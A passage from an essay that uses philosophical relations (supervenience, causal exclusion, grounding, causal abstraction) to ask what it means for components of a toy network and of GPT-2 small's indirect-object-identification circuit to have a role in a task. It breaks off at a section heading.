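The experiment used only eight patterns and one brain signal averaged over people, and other signals or tasks might pick out different heads. Pinier and colleagues also note that zero ablation of a head may have a small effect because other heads make overlapping contributions, so some of the apparently idle heads could be more like a than like c.

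### One outcome, many component states

Supervenience allows the same outcome to occur with different component states. Philosophers call this multiple realizability and mostly discuss it in relation to minds, which might run on brains or computers. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, illustrate it with chess, which people can play on a board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. A piece counts as a pawn because of its starting position and legal moves, whatever it is made of.

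In the example network, y = 0.7 when (a, b) is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Neither a = 1 nor b = 1 is therefore necessary for the outcome, and we cannot infer from a = 0 whether y is above the threshold. The more ways a network can reach the same outcome, the less we can infer about that outcome from the value of any single component.

Large sets qualify much more easily, because adding components to a base always gives another base. Since {a, b} qualifies, so does {a, b, c}, and the whole network qualifies if any part of it does. Supervenience is therefore poorly suited to assigning roles to single heads or neurons, but it is a useful test of whether a proposed circuit is complete. If two runs agree on every component in the circuit but differ in the outcome, the circuit leaves something out. For example, {a, b} has the values (1, 0) both in the normal run with x = 1 and in the run with d forced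 to −0.6, but y is above 0.5 only in the normal run.

Trained networks also vary in which components they use. Hu and colleagues cite research in which the algorithm for a task stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. McGrath and Russin argue that components are still worth studying. Someone who watches chess without knowing the rules can infer that the front-row pieces probably all move alike because they have the same size and shape. Researchers who do not yet know a network's algorithm similarly need whatever clues they can get from its components.

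### The exclusion argument

If the heads in a circuit are enough to produce the output, it is unclear what the circuit itself is left to cause. Kim raised this problem for minds. He asked how a mental state could cause an action if it supervenes on a brain state that is already a sufficient cause of the action. His argument can be adapted to a circuit whose state is, say, "carries the name Mary":

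1. The circuit's state supervenes on the heads' activity but is not identical to it, since different patterns of activity could carry the same name.
2. In any given run, the heads' activity is a sufficient cause of the output.
3. An event has at most one sufficient cause, unless it is overdetermined.
4. The circuit's state and the heads' activity do not overdetermine the output.
5. So the circuit's state does not cause the output.

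The third premise is close to Kim's wording in a 1991 passage, which *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* reproduces. Baumgartner supports the fourth by pointing out that ordinary overdetermining causes act along independent paths, as two identical carriers would in a network. A circuit, by contrast, affects the output only through its heads.

One could reject the first premise and say that in each run the circuit's state is identical to the heads' activity. There would then be one cause with two descriptions, and no second cause to exclude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes other replies that adopt a different theory of events, properties or causation.

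The argument also seems to prove too much. A head's output supervenes on many multiplications and additions, which supervene on the physical states of a chip. If the circuit loses its causal role to the heads, the heads should lose theirs to the chip, and "this head raises the score of Mary" would be as false as the claim about the circuit. This is a good reason to suspect a mistake in the premises, though it doesn't show what the mistake is.

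### Woodward's reply

Baumgartner used the argument against Woodward's own theory in 2009. Showing that the circuit's state causes the output would require changing that state while holding the output's other causes fixed, including the heads' activity. This is impossible because the circuit's state cannot change unless the heads' activity does. This dependence also makes interventions on a whole mechanism fat-handed, but the conclusion here is that the whole has no effects.

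Woodward replies in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011, final version 2015) that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed. His theory requires controlling for other variables only where it makes sense to vary them separately. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, he calls this condition independent fixability, which requires that it be possible to set each variable to any of its values while setting the others to any of theirs. "Saying hello" and "saying hello loudly" fail this condition because nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello.

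The variable P, "x is present", also cannot be set independently of the pair {a, b}, because the pair realizes it. Woodward would therefore not ask what happens to y when P changes and the pair stays the same. The components a, b and d can each take any value regardless of the others' values, so holding some fixed while changing another is a proper test of what they cause.

Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, describes Woodward's main example, in which total cholesterol is defined as the sum of high-density and low-density cholesterol. If we had to hold the total and the high-density part fixed, we could never change the low-density part, and we would have to conclude, absurdly, that it has no effect on heart disease. Likewise, if t is defined as a + b, nobody can change a while holding t and b fixed, but a still affects y.

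Woodward therefore amends his definition so that an intervention on a variable may also change whatever that variable supervenes on. Patching a and b together then counts as an intervention on P. This patch moves y across the threshold, so P is a cause of the outcome.

Baetu objects that this gives up an essential rule of experiments. If an intervention changes both a mental state and its basis in the brain, researchers cannot tell which change produced the effect. He adds that neuroscientists' experiments test for causation, so they provide no independent evidence that mental states supervene on brain states. This is less of a problem for a network, because the researcher defines P as a function of a and b and so knows that the relation holds.

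His complaint about definitions applies more directly. He argues that total cholesterol, however one defines it, will affect disease through the two kinds of cholesterol that go into it. By the same reasoning, any combination of component values that includes *a* might count as a cause of *y*, and a researcher could invent as many circuit states as she liked.

Woodward also requires that each value of an upper-level variable have the same effect however the lower level realizes it, or the variable is not a cause. This excludes many of these inventions. For example, setting a gas to a given temperature has much the same effect on its pressure whatever the individual molecules are doing. Let k = a + c, and suppose x = 1 and b is held at 0. Then k = 1 can mean a = 1 and c = 0, which gives y = 0.7, or a = 0 and c = 1, which gives y = −0.3, so k is not a cause of the outcome. P meets the condition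 when d has its normal value, because both (1, 0) and (0, 1) put y above the threshold.

Whether the condition holds depends on what one wants to explain. If the pair is (1, 1), P is still 1 but y is 1.7, so P has a uniform effect on whether y is above 0.5 but not on the exact value of y. Causal abstraction is stricter than supervenience for a similar reason, since it requires interventions at the two levels to have matching results.

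Gebharter and Sekatskaya's *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (2024) develops a stronger version of the exclusion argument and suggests avoiding it by making supervenience probabilistic. That would be hard to apply to P, because the values of a and b determine P with certainty.

On Woodward's view, a researcher can say both that a circuit causes an output and that its heads do, but should not add the two effects together. In a run with x = 1, giving a and b their x = 0 values lowers y by 1. Setting P to 0 in that run also lowers y by 1, but this is the same decrease, not an additional one.

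## Grounding: the task counts as done in virtue of other facts

Over normal runs, the example network's outcome supervenes on the unused copy c just as it does on the main carrier a, so supervenience doesn't explain why the outcome holds. To explain this, many philosophers now use grounding, which *Logic of Grounding* describes as one fact obtaining in virtue of others. In a well-known example of the difference, Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates must either both exist or both not exist, as Alastair Wilson (2016) points out, so supervenience runs in both directions. But the set exists because Socrates does, not the other way round.

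The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) begins with truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. The strike had earlier causes, such as how the employer handled deductions from their pay, and the picketing was not one of them. Picketing also differs from striking, because the drivers could have struck by following every safety rule so carefully that work nearly stopped.

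Under the grounding proposal, a component has a role in a task if facts about its activity are among the facts in virtue of which the task counts as done. Philosophers have long used phrases like "in virtue of" to hint at an idea, then dropped them when they had to be precise. Rosen (2010) argues that the notions behind these phrases are clear enough to keep, with minor refinement.

### Full and partial grounds

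Facts fully ground another fact if they explain it completely. Fine defines a partial ground of a fact as a truth that, alone or together with other truths, fully grounds it. The picketing only partly grounds the strike, since people can also picket a company they don't work for. A full ground would include the fact that the picketers drive for the company they are picketing.

Either P or Q, if true, fully grounds "P or Q", whereas only the two together fully ground "P and Q". The pair {a, b} stores that x is present whenever a or b is 1. In the normal run with x = 1, a is 1 and b is 0, so the fact that a is 1 fully grounds the fact that the pair stores the signal, and the silent backup b plays no part. If someone sets a to 0, b rises to 1 and the fact that b is 1 becomes the full ground instead. Grounding therefore distinguishes a from b, which supervenience could not do because it needed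 both members of the pair.

Grounding also requires that the facts on both sides actually hold. In the normal run, b isn't 1, so nothing can hold in virtue of b's being 1.

Most philosophers who use the notion of grounding take it to be asymmetric and transitive. Leuenberger (2023) lists these features along with irreflexivity, which means that no fact grounds itself. Most also accept a principle of relevance, on which adding an irrelevant fact to a full ground does not give another full ground.

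The relevance principle rules out grounds that include irrelevant facts. Beijing's existence grounds the existence of the set whose only member is Beijing, but Beijing's existence together with the fact that Gomer is a good dog does not. Supervenience allows such additions, which is why {a, b, c} counted as a base whenever {a, b} did. Grounding does not, so if c is irrelevant, the values of a, b and c together do not ground the task's being done. But philosophers such as Rosen treat full grounding as primitive, so there is no further definition that could be used to test relevance, and the evidence that c is irrelevant still has to come from the wiring or from experiments.

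In *Grounding is not a strict order*, Rodriguez-Pereyra denies that grounding is irreflexive, asymmetric or transitive. Naomi Thompson argues against asymmetry with the example of density, which is mass divided by volume. She suggests that an object's volume and density each partly ground the other. The network has a similar equation, y = a + b + d, which can be rearranged as a = y − b − d. But an equation can be rearranged even when the dependence runs in only one direction. The network sets a from x before y has any value, so y's being 0.7 does not even partly ground a's being 1.

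Philosophers also disagree about whether a full ground must guarantee what it grounds, and this affects claims about accuracy. Suppose someone says that the example network is right on every input. It is right when x = 0 and when x = 1, and Alexander Skiles would count instances like these as a full ground of the general claim. The usual view also requires the fact that there are no other inputs. On that view, a perfect score on a test set holds partly in virtue of the fact that its builders included no other inputs.

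### What makes an answer correct

The example network's answer is correct if it matches an answer key. Suppose the key lists "on" for x = 1 and "off" for x = 0, and the network answers "on" whenever y is above 0.5. When x = 1, the answer is correct in virtue of the fact that the network answered "on" and the fact that the key lists "on". The second fact is about the key, which lies outside the network.

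Suppose someone reverses the key and leaves the network unchanged. The table compares the intact network with one that has both a and b set to zero.

| Run | y when x = 1 | y when x = 0 | Correct by the original key | Correct by the reversed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 0.7 | 0 | both inputs | neither |
| a and b set to zero | −0.3 | 0 | x = 0 only | x = 1 only |

The ablation lowers accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent under the original key and raises it from 0 to 50 per cent under the reversed key. Under both keys, the network has the same weights and activities, and the ablation lowers y by 1 when x = 1. Reversing the key therefore makes "these components help the network get the right answer" false, while "these components raise y" stays true.

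The new key also changes the status of finished runs, without influencing the past. An old answer can become incorrect in the same way that a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child, even if the woman is asleep on another continent.

Labels can also affect a network causally, through training, but this relation is separate from grounding. Training labels help set the weights, which help produce the answer. A test label doesn't influence the answer, but it is part of what makes the answer correct. If someone tests a network on its training data, the same label can both influence the answer and be part of what makes it correct.

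Causing an output is therefore different from making it correct. A head that copies "Mary" into the output helps cause the answer "Mary". That answer is correct because it matches the name the sentence calls for, and the head has no influence over which name that is. Some goal states have no such external standard. If the goal is that y equals 0.7, the network's own state is enough to achieve it.

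### Two readings of the final sum

Whether any of the components' values are among the grounds of success depends on how we understand y = a + b + d.

On one reading, the sum is a causal step in which the computer holds three numbers, adds them and stores the result somewhere else. On this reading, a and d helped to cause y's value of 0.7, and b is a cause in Woodward's sense because changing it would change y. The fact that y passes the threshold holds in virtue of only two facts, that y is 0.7 and that the threshold is 0.5. The components cause the first of these facts but are not themselves grounds for y passing the threshold.

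On the other reading, y is nothing over and above the sum, just as a shopping bill's total is nothing over and above its items. Then the facts that a is 1, b is 0 and d is −0.3 jointly ground the fact that y is 0.7, and by transitivity each partly grounds the fact that y passes the threshold.

| Fact in the run with x = 1 | If the sum is a causal step | If y is nothing over and above the sum |
|---|---|---|
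| a is 1 | causes y's value | partial ground of passing |
| b is 0 | causes y's value, in Woodward's sense | partial ground of passing |
| c is 1 | neither | neither |
| d is −0.3 | causes y's value | partial ground of passing, if transitivity holds |
| y is 0.7 | partial ground of passing | partial ground of passing |
| the threshold is 0.5 | partial ground of passing | partial ground of passing |

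The fact that b is 0 helps ground the fact that y is 0.7, though this may seem odd. The values of a and d, 1 and −0.3, don't settle that y is 0.7 unless b is 0. Similarly, a bill's total depends on a free item being free, since the total would be higher if the item had a price. For y to pass the threshold, b only has to be above −0.2. It is above −0.2 in virtue of being 0, although one could argue that its particular value doesn't matter because its formula guarantees that it is above −0.2.

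The backup therefore partly grounds the value of y, but it plays no part in grounding the fact that the pair stores the signal, so a claim about what grounds success has to specify which fact is grounded.

Woodward's condition of independent fixability suggests a way to choose between the readings. If a researcher can overwrite y without changing a, b or d, as she can in most programs, then y is a separate quantity and the sum is a causal step. But many quantities in interpretability papers exist only in the researcher's analysis. For example, the model computes scores for "Mary" and "John", and the researcher subtracts one from the other afterwards. Nobody can change the difference without changing at least one score. The two scores therefore ground the difference, and everything earlier in the model is at most a cause of the scores.

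### Whether a component that hinders the goal can ground it

On the second reading, component d partly grounds the fact that y passes the threshold, even though d lowers y. Jonathan Schaffer has used a similar case against the transitivity of grounding. A small dent in a metal globe partly grounds the globe's having its exact shape, and its having that shape grounds its being roughly spherical. If grounding is transitive, the dent partly grounds the globe's being roughly spherical. Schaffer objects that the globe is roughly spherical despite the dent, and y seems to pass the threshold despite d in the same way.

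Jon Litland defends transitivity by arguing that the dent, together with the globe's shape everywhere else, fully grounds the globe's being roughly round, and that any member of a full ground is a partial ground. This reply is rather convincing for d. The values of a and b don't guarantee that y passes, since d could be −0.6, so the full ground has to include something about d.

For y to pass, d must be above −0.5. The fact that d is −0.3 guarantees this, but it also guarantees that d is below 0, which works against the goal. Schaffer's own solution can separate the two by making grounding contrastive, so that one fact rather than an alternative grounds another fact rather than an alternative. The fact that d is −0.3 rather than −0.6 grounds y's passing rather than failing, but the fact that d is −0.3 rather than 0 does not, since y passes at both values. Researchers make the same kind of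 choice between contrasts when they decide what to replace an ablated component with.

Causation has similar cases. In *Metaphysical Causation*, Alastair Wilson (2018) describes a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks and survives. The boulder caused her to duck and the ducking caused her to survive, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused her to survive. He suggests that the more seriously something threatened an outcome, the more we resist calling it a cause of that outcome. Component d is a considerable threat, since it takes away 0.3 of the 0.5 by which y would otherwise clear the threshold.

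I think Litland is right that d is a partial ground on the second reading. But then a partial ground need not help, so anyone who uses "contributes to" to mean "helps" needs to report the direction of the contribution separately.

### Structural equations for grounding

Schaffer's larger project is to model grounding on causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed in 2016 using structural equation models for both. Such a model lists variables and gives an equation for each variable that depends on others. The example network already has this form, and two more equations extend it from the output to success. Let θ be the threshold and L the label, which is 1 if the answer in the key is "on" and 0 if it is "off".

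- G = 1 if y is above θ, and 0 otherwise
- C = 1 if G equals L, and 0 otherwise

G is 1 if the network answers "on", and C is 1 if the answer is correct. With x = 1, θ = 0.5 and L = 1, both are 1. Changing L to 0 makes C = 0 and changes nothing else. Raising θ to 0.8 instead makes both G and C 0. Setting a and b to 0 also makes both 0, but by changing y. One model therefore covers both the causal steps inside the network and the non-causal steps from output to success, although someone still has to mark which steps are causal.

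The model also inherits the problem of overdetermination. If a researcher sets both a and b to 1, each fully grounds the fact that a or b is 1, but a test that changes one at a time detects neither ground. Alastair Wilson notes the same difficulty with "P or Q" and answers that redundant causes raise it too, so the more refined causal tests should handle both cases.

Kathrin Koslicki's *Where Grounding and Causation Part Ways* argues that structural equations transfer from causation to grounding less smoothly than Schaffer hopes. One difference between the two concerns interventions. A researcher can set a to 0 while x is 1, but she cannot set G to 0 while y is 0.7 and θ is 0.5, because that would require 0.7 to be no greater than 0.5. Wilson accepts that a theory of grounding must make sense of impossible suppositions like this one. Even if he is right, nobody can carry out the intervention,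 so ablation and patching can test the steps up to y but not the step from y to G.

### Whether grounding is a kind of causation

Schaffer treats grounding and causation as two species of a wider kind. Wilson goes further and argues that grounding is a kind of causation. In ordinary causation, such as a stone breaking a window, a law of nature connects the cause to the effect, but no law of nature plays this role in grounding. *Metaphysical Causation* defends this view partly for its economy, since it replaces two basic notions with one and makes all explanations causal.

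The most obvious objection to counting grounding as causation is that causes usually come before their effects, while grounds usually hold at the same time as what they ground. Wilson replies that both generalizations have exceptions. For example, he may be able to refer to Montana now in virtue of his past contact with it. The selected-effect theory of function would supply another exception, because component d would have its function today in virtue of training that ended long ago. Wilson also replies to those who find it obvious that grounding isn't causation that what seems obvious can be wrong, as when it seemed obvious that birds weren't dinosaurs.

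By his criterion, whether the final sum is causation or grounding depends on how we think of the network. When a chip adds three stored numbers, the laws of physics connect them to the stored result, so the step is ordinary causation. If we think of the network only as a mathematical function, arithmetic alone connects a, b and d to y, so the step is grounding. But arithmetic then also connects x to a, so every step in the network would be grounding. Researchers who claim that components cause outputs should therefore be talking about runs on a machine.

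In *Grounding is not Causation*, Sara Bernstein argues against treating grounding as a kind of causation. Causal models are appealing because they support strong inferences, and Andersen argues in *Running Causation Aground* that stretching them to fit grounding distorts the features that make those inferences possible. Her worry seems justified for claims about components' roles. If grounds were causes, the answer key would be a cause of the network's success, along with the network's components. A researcher who corrected the key and saw accuracy rise by five points would have changed a cause of success without changing anything the network does.

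### One general relation or several specific ones

Jessica Wilson doubts that we need a general relation of grounding. In "No Work for a Theory of Grounding" (2014), she distinguishes capital-G Grounding, a single primitive relation, from the many specific relations that philosophers already had. Her examples of specific relations, given in an interview with Marshall in *Just Make Sense*, include identity, realization, the part-whole relation and constitutive mechanisms. Three of these are also candidates for assigning task roles to network components.

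She objects mainly that a bare claim of Grounding gives too little information. Suppose someone claims that a circuit's storage of a name is Grounded in the activity of its heads. The heads might be parts of the circuit, they might jointly realize a variable in an algorithm, or their activities might make up a longer process. These possibilities have different consequences, since c is a part of the example network but realizes nothing in its algorithm. Once we know which relation holds, she argues, we learn nothing more by calling it a case of Grounding. She also denies that the specific relations share enough formal features to justify positing a single relation behind them all.

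Karen Bennett's *Making Things Up* (2017) takes a middle position, treating grounding and causation as distinct members of a family of "building relations". They may indeed belong to one family, but "this head helps to build the right answer" would be even less informative than a claim about Grounding, because it would leave open whether the head helps to cause the answer or to ground it.

Defenders of the general notion reply that it is useful when the details are unknown. Sider, in *Wilson against ground*, points out that physicalists want to say that everything holds in virtue of physical facts without first settling how. Likewise, an interpretability researcher can be confident that a model does whatever it does on a prompt in virtue of its weights, its input and the way it computes, before she knows what any attention head does. Sider also observes that we can define the general relation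 as holding whenever some specific grounding relation holds, which would make it harmless.

Another reply is that the specific relations don't always settle what explains what. A head is part of a circuit, and the circuit moves a name because of what its heads do. But the head's output counts as a signal for that name partly because of how the rest of the circuit uses it. So although the circuit is not part of the head, some facts about the head are explained by facts about the circuit, just as other facts about the circuit are explained by facts about its heads. Jessica Wilson answers by taking it as basic which things are fundamental and using that to fix the direction of explanation. For a network, one might treat the weights and the input as fundamental, but the researcher would still have to work out which facts about a head depend on the circuit around it.

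A researcher making a role claim should therefore give the specific relation first wherever one is available, as it usually is for the step from output to success. For y, being 0.7 is a specific way of being above 0.5, just as being burgundy is a specific way of being red, and this relation is on Jessica Wilson's list. Whether an answer is correct depends only on how it compares with the key. Whether or not both are cases of some deeper relation, a researcher who reports that a head "makes the model right" should be able to say what the head does to the output and whose key the output has to match.

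## One language-model circuit judged by each relation

In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), this circuit has become the most common benchmark for methods that locate important components. Researchers have therefore tested it in many ways, so the relations can be compared on a real model.

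### The task and its scores

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Researchers call the task indirect object identification because the correct name is the sentence's indirect object.

Their main score is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's logit. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. But the right name's average probability was only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the model's accuracy as 79.7 per cent, presumably because it compares the right name with every other word, not just the repeated name.

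The two measures correspond to different goal states. A head that raised both names equally would add nothing to the lead, but it could help the right name score higher than a word like "the". The verdicts below concern the lead because nearly all the published experiments measured it.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

The experiments compared each sentence with one that had the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name repeated. In path patching, the researchers replaced a head's activity with its activity on the three-name sentence, but only along chosen paths. They found the three Name Mover Heads, which raise the lead, and the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower it, by patching the direct paths to the output.

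Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Movers attend to the right name. They patched the paths into the Name Movers' queries, which help determine where those heads attend, and found four influential heads in layers 7 and 8. On average, these four heads place 51 per cent of their attention from the last word on the second "John". Patching them made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John", so the researchers called them S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, the repeated name.

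The S-Inhibition Heads get their information from heads that work at the second "John". Three Duplicate Token Heads attend from there to the first "John", and four Induction Heads attend to the word after it, "went". The Induction Heads can find that word because two Previous Token Heads have marked it as following "John".

The S-Inhibition Heads mostly pass along the position of the first "John", not the name itself. The researchers showed this by patching the heads with activity from altered sentences. Reversing the position information took the right name's lead over the repeated name from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name information took it only to 1.77. Reversing both took it to −3.16, so the repeated name then led by almost as much as the right name had before.

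Finally, they removed all three Name Movers by mean ablation, and the lead fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads, called the Backup Name Mover Heads, now had a direct effect above 2 per cent, a cut-off the researchers admit was arbitrary.

### How well the circuit has held up

The circuit's 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the lead when every other head was ablated. A simpler circuit without the backups and Negative Name Movers came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 logits compared with 0.46. Wang and colleagues tested whether each circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the two. The 26-head circuit behaved much like the model when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, so they knew in 2022 that the circuit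 was incomplete.

Later studies supported many of the labels. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used only the weights and classified all three Name Movers as copying names and both Negative Name Movers as suppressing them. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) started from sparse features and found counterparts to the Name Mover, S-Inhibition, Induction and Previous Token Heads.

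Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the circuit explains the model's successes much better than its failures. They compared the two names' scores in the circuit and in the full model. When they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the sentences that the model got right but on only 15.2 per cent of those that the model got wrong. When the two disagreed, the circuit was usually right and the model wrong.

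The heads outside the circuit also interact with it. They increase the lead when the circuit is working but reduce it when the circuit is not. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched these outside heads with their activity on three-name sentences, which lowered the lead by 1.44. When the circuit's own heads had already been patched, patching the outside heads raised the lead by 1.08.

The circuit may also be specific to this copy of the model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that, when patched from another sentence, reliably produces that sentence's answer. In GPT-2 small, the set had three heads. In each of five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their training seed, it had two, although all six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate.

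### Seven classes under seven relations

The table lists a verdict for each class of head. P marks verdicts taken directly from published measurements or claims, and D marks verdicts derived by applying the relation's definition to the published facts. Causes are split into two columns because total and direct effects differ so much.

| Head class | Total effect of one head | Direct effect | Causal abstraction | Parthood | Mutual manipulability | Supervenience | Grounding |
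|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | helps (P) | none (D) | role shared with Induction Heads (D) | yes (P) | yes (D) | not guaranteed (D) | no (D) |
| Previous Token | helps (P) | none (D) | no step of its own (D) | yes (P) | yes (D) | no (D) | no (D) |
| Induction | helps (P) | none (D) | role shared with Duplicate Token Heads (D) | yes (P) | yes (D) | not guaranteed (D) | no (D) |
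| S-Inhibition | helps (P) | little (P) | role as a group (D) | yes (P) | yes (D) | yes, cheaply (D) | partial (D) |
| Name Mover | smaller than the direct effect suggests (P) | helps strongly (P) | role as a group, perhaps with backups (D) | yes (P) | yes (D) | yes, cheaply (D) | partial (D) |
| Backup Name Mover | varies by head (P) | little until the Name Movers are gone (P) | at most a shared role (D) | yes (P) | yes for most (D) | yes, cheaply (D) | partial (D) |
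| Negative Name Mover | hinders (P) | hinders strongly (P) | none in the simple algorithm (D) | yes (P) | yes (D) | yes, cheaply (D) | partial (D) |

The parthood column only repeats Wang and colleagues' list. If they had chosen the simpler circuit, which matched the model's score slightly better, two of the classes would have had no role.

The first three classes have no direct effect because they act at earlier words, so their output can reach the last word only through other heads.

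For causal abstraction, the relevant algorithm has three steps: find the names, drop the repeated one, and output the remaining one. The S-Inhibition Heads match the variable for which name to drop, because reversing their information reverses the answer, as it would in the algorithm. Patching the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with reversed position information lowered the lead at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did, so these earlier heads appear to store the same variable. Matching the Previous Token Heads to a variable would require a more detailed algorithm, with a step for how the Induction Heads find their word.

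No one has run the philosophers' full test of mutual manipulability on every class. The entries rest on evidence that changing the names changes what the heads do and that patching the heads changes the lead. Chhabra and colleagues trained the behaviour out of the model, and their experiments give more direct evidence for the last two steps of the circuit.

The supervenience column records whether a class's activity determines which name the model ranks higher in normal runs. The Previous Token Heads' activity cannot determine this, because they act before the repeated name appears. Two sentences can be identical until one continues "John gave" and the other "Mary gave", and their right answers differ. The activity of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads reflects the repetition but not the words after it, which might affect the ranking. The other four classes act at the last word, after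 the whole sentence. They almost certainly meet the condition, because different sentences rarely produce exactly the same activity, but nearly any other head at that position would meet it too.

The entries in the grounding column assume that a name's score is just the sum of its terms, so every head that writes at the last word supplies a partial ground for that score. If adding the terms is instead a causal step, every entry in the column becomes "no".

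### Name Movers: large contributions, small losses

The causal measures can differ widely for the same head, as they do for head 9.9 (the tenth head in the tenth layer, counting from zero). When Vaidvanathan and colleagues copied its normal activity into runs on three-name sentences, the lead rose by 2.575, more than for any other head. When they copied its activity from three-name runs into normal runs, the lead fell by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest fall. A researcher who ranked heads only by how far the lead falls without their normal activity would conclude that the circuit's strongest name-copier is a minor component.

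Much of the missing loss comes from head 10.7, one of the two Negative Name Movers. Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the signal of heads 9.9 and 9.6 and measured how ten later heads responded. Head 10.7 responded seven times as strongly as the next most responsive head. When the Name Movers promote "Mary" less, head 10.7 suppresses it less. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Copy Suppression* that the two Negative Name Movers accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads when all three Name Movers were removed.

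Most other relations give the Name Movers a role because these heads write the name, changing the names changes what they write, and they lie between the input and the answer. The finding by He and colleagues that one or two heads cannot carry the answer in GPT-2 small suggests that, under causal abstraction, the role belongs to a group. It doesn't establish that the three Name Movers are that group, because it concerns how many heads are enough, and a small set could also control the answer from an earlier step, as the S-Inhibition Heads do.

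It is reasonable to conclude that the Name Movers do most of the copying in a normal run, but that the model does not depend on them very much. These claims conflict only if "has a role" means both that a component does the copying and that the model depends on it.

### Backups: one label for several kinds of head

Few of the Backup Name Movers behave like component b in the example network, which is inactive until a fails. Wang and colleagues found that four of them attend to names much as the Name Movers do, even in the intact model. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the repeated name, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

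Their responses to damage vary too. When all the Name Movers were removed, the total effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, roughly as expected of a backup. The effect of head 11.2 reversed, from lowering the lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the four heads most like Name Movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same total effect with or without the Name Movers.

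That doesn't contradict the 2022 finding, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by their direct effects after the knockout. But it does make "backup" a poor description of these three heads, which resemble Name Movers with little influence on the result more than standby replacements.

Ahmad and colleagues object to the label because they doubt that these heads switch on. Of the seven later heads they class as backups, five increased their contribution linearly as the Name Movers' signal weakened, and two barely responded. But b also responds linearly, although it normally contributes nothing.

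The relations assign different roles to backups largely because they cover different runs. Total effect in the intact model gives head 10.2 almost no role, while any relation that counts damaged runs gives it a clear one. Head 11.2 has a role in both cases, but with opposite signs. Mutual manipulability supports a role for the real backups more than for b, because most of them respond to the names in normal runs and can change the lead when patched.

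### Negative Name Movers: opposing the answer, improving the model

Both Negative Name Movers reduce the correct name's lead. Replacing head 10.7's activity with its activity on a three-name sentence raises the lead by 1.25, and doing the same to head 11.10 raises it by 0.83. These effects depend on the rest of the circuit. Without one of the S-Inhibition Heads, both figures fall by half, and without the Name Movers, head 10.7 instead increases the lead by 0.27.

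McDougall and colleagues explained this behaviour by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. There, the head lowers the scores of words that earlier layers predict and that already appear in the context, an operation they call copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict another "love", and lowering its score makes "war" more likely.

The weights support this account. In a simplified test of what the head looks for, for 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary it attended most to the word the model was predicting. In a test of what it writes, for 84.7 per cent of words, the word itself was among the ten whose scores fell most when the head attended to it. Removing everything the head does except copy suppression preserved 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions. On average, the head improves those predictions.

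So head 10.7 hinders the Mary-and-John task and helps with the training objective by doing the same thing in both. Copy suppression is the kind of single operation an invariantist looks for, and it correctly predicts that the head does harm and that the harm disappears when no earlier component predicts "Mary". A contextualist can still say that the head's contribution differs between the two goals, but the two positions hardly disagree here about anything a researcher could measure.

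The operation might not carry over to other models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found one active negative head in the corresponding circuit of GPT-2 medium that seems to lower the score of the repeated name directly. That would help with the task, so the label "negative" describes the direction in which a head writes, not whether it hinders the task.

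Under causal abstraction, the Negative Name Movers have no role in an algorithm that only selects which name to output, but an algorithm that computes the size of "Mary"'s lead would need a term for them. If one reads the score as a sum, they are partial grounds of "Mary" being ahead, even though they reduce its lead.

### The example network beside the circuit

The verdicts on the example network's four components show the same pattern more simply. The table gives the verdicts for the run with x = 1, unless an entry refers to other runs.

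| Relation | a (main carrier) | b (silent backup) | c (unused copy) | d (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect on y | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Direct effect on y | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Causal abstraction ("x is present") | role with b | role with a | none | none |
| Part of the calculation of y | yes | yes, with an entry of 0 | no | yes |
| Mutual manipulability ("y above 0.5") | passes | passes one way | passes one way | passes only at abnormal values |
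| In a smallest supervenience base, normal runs | yes | no | yes | yes |
| In a smallest base, any component values | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Partial ground of success, if y is a sum | yes | yes | no | yes |

Component a has a large direct effect but no total effect, and the same is nearly true of the Name Movers. Component d behaves like a Negative Name Mover except that it takes its value from the input, so removing a does not weaken it. In GPT-2 small, the suppressor is one of the main reasons removing a carrier has so little effect. The circuit has no equivalent of component c, because Wang and colleagues included only heads that affected the lead.

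### Which components to edit

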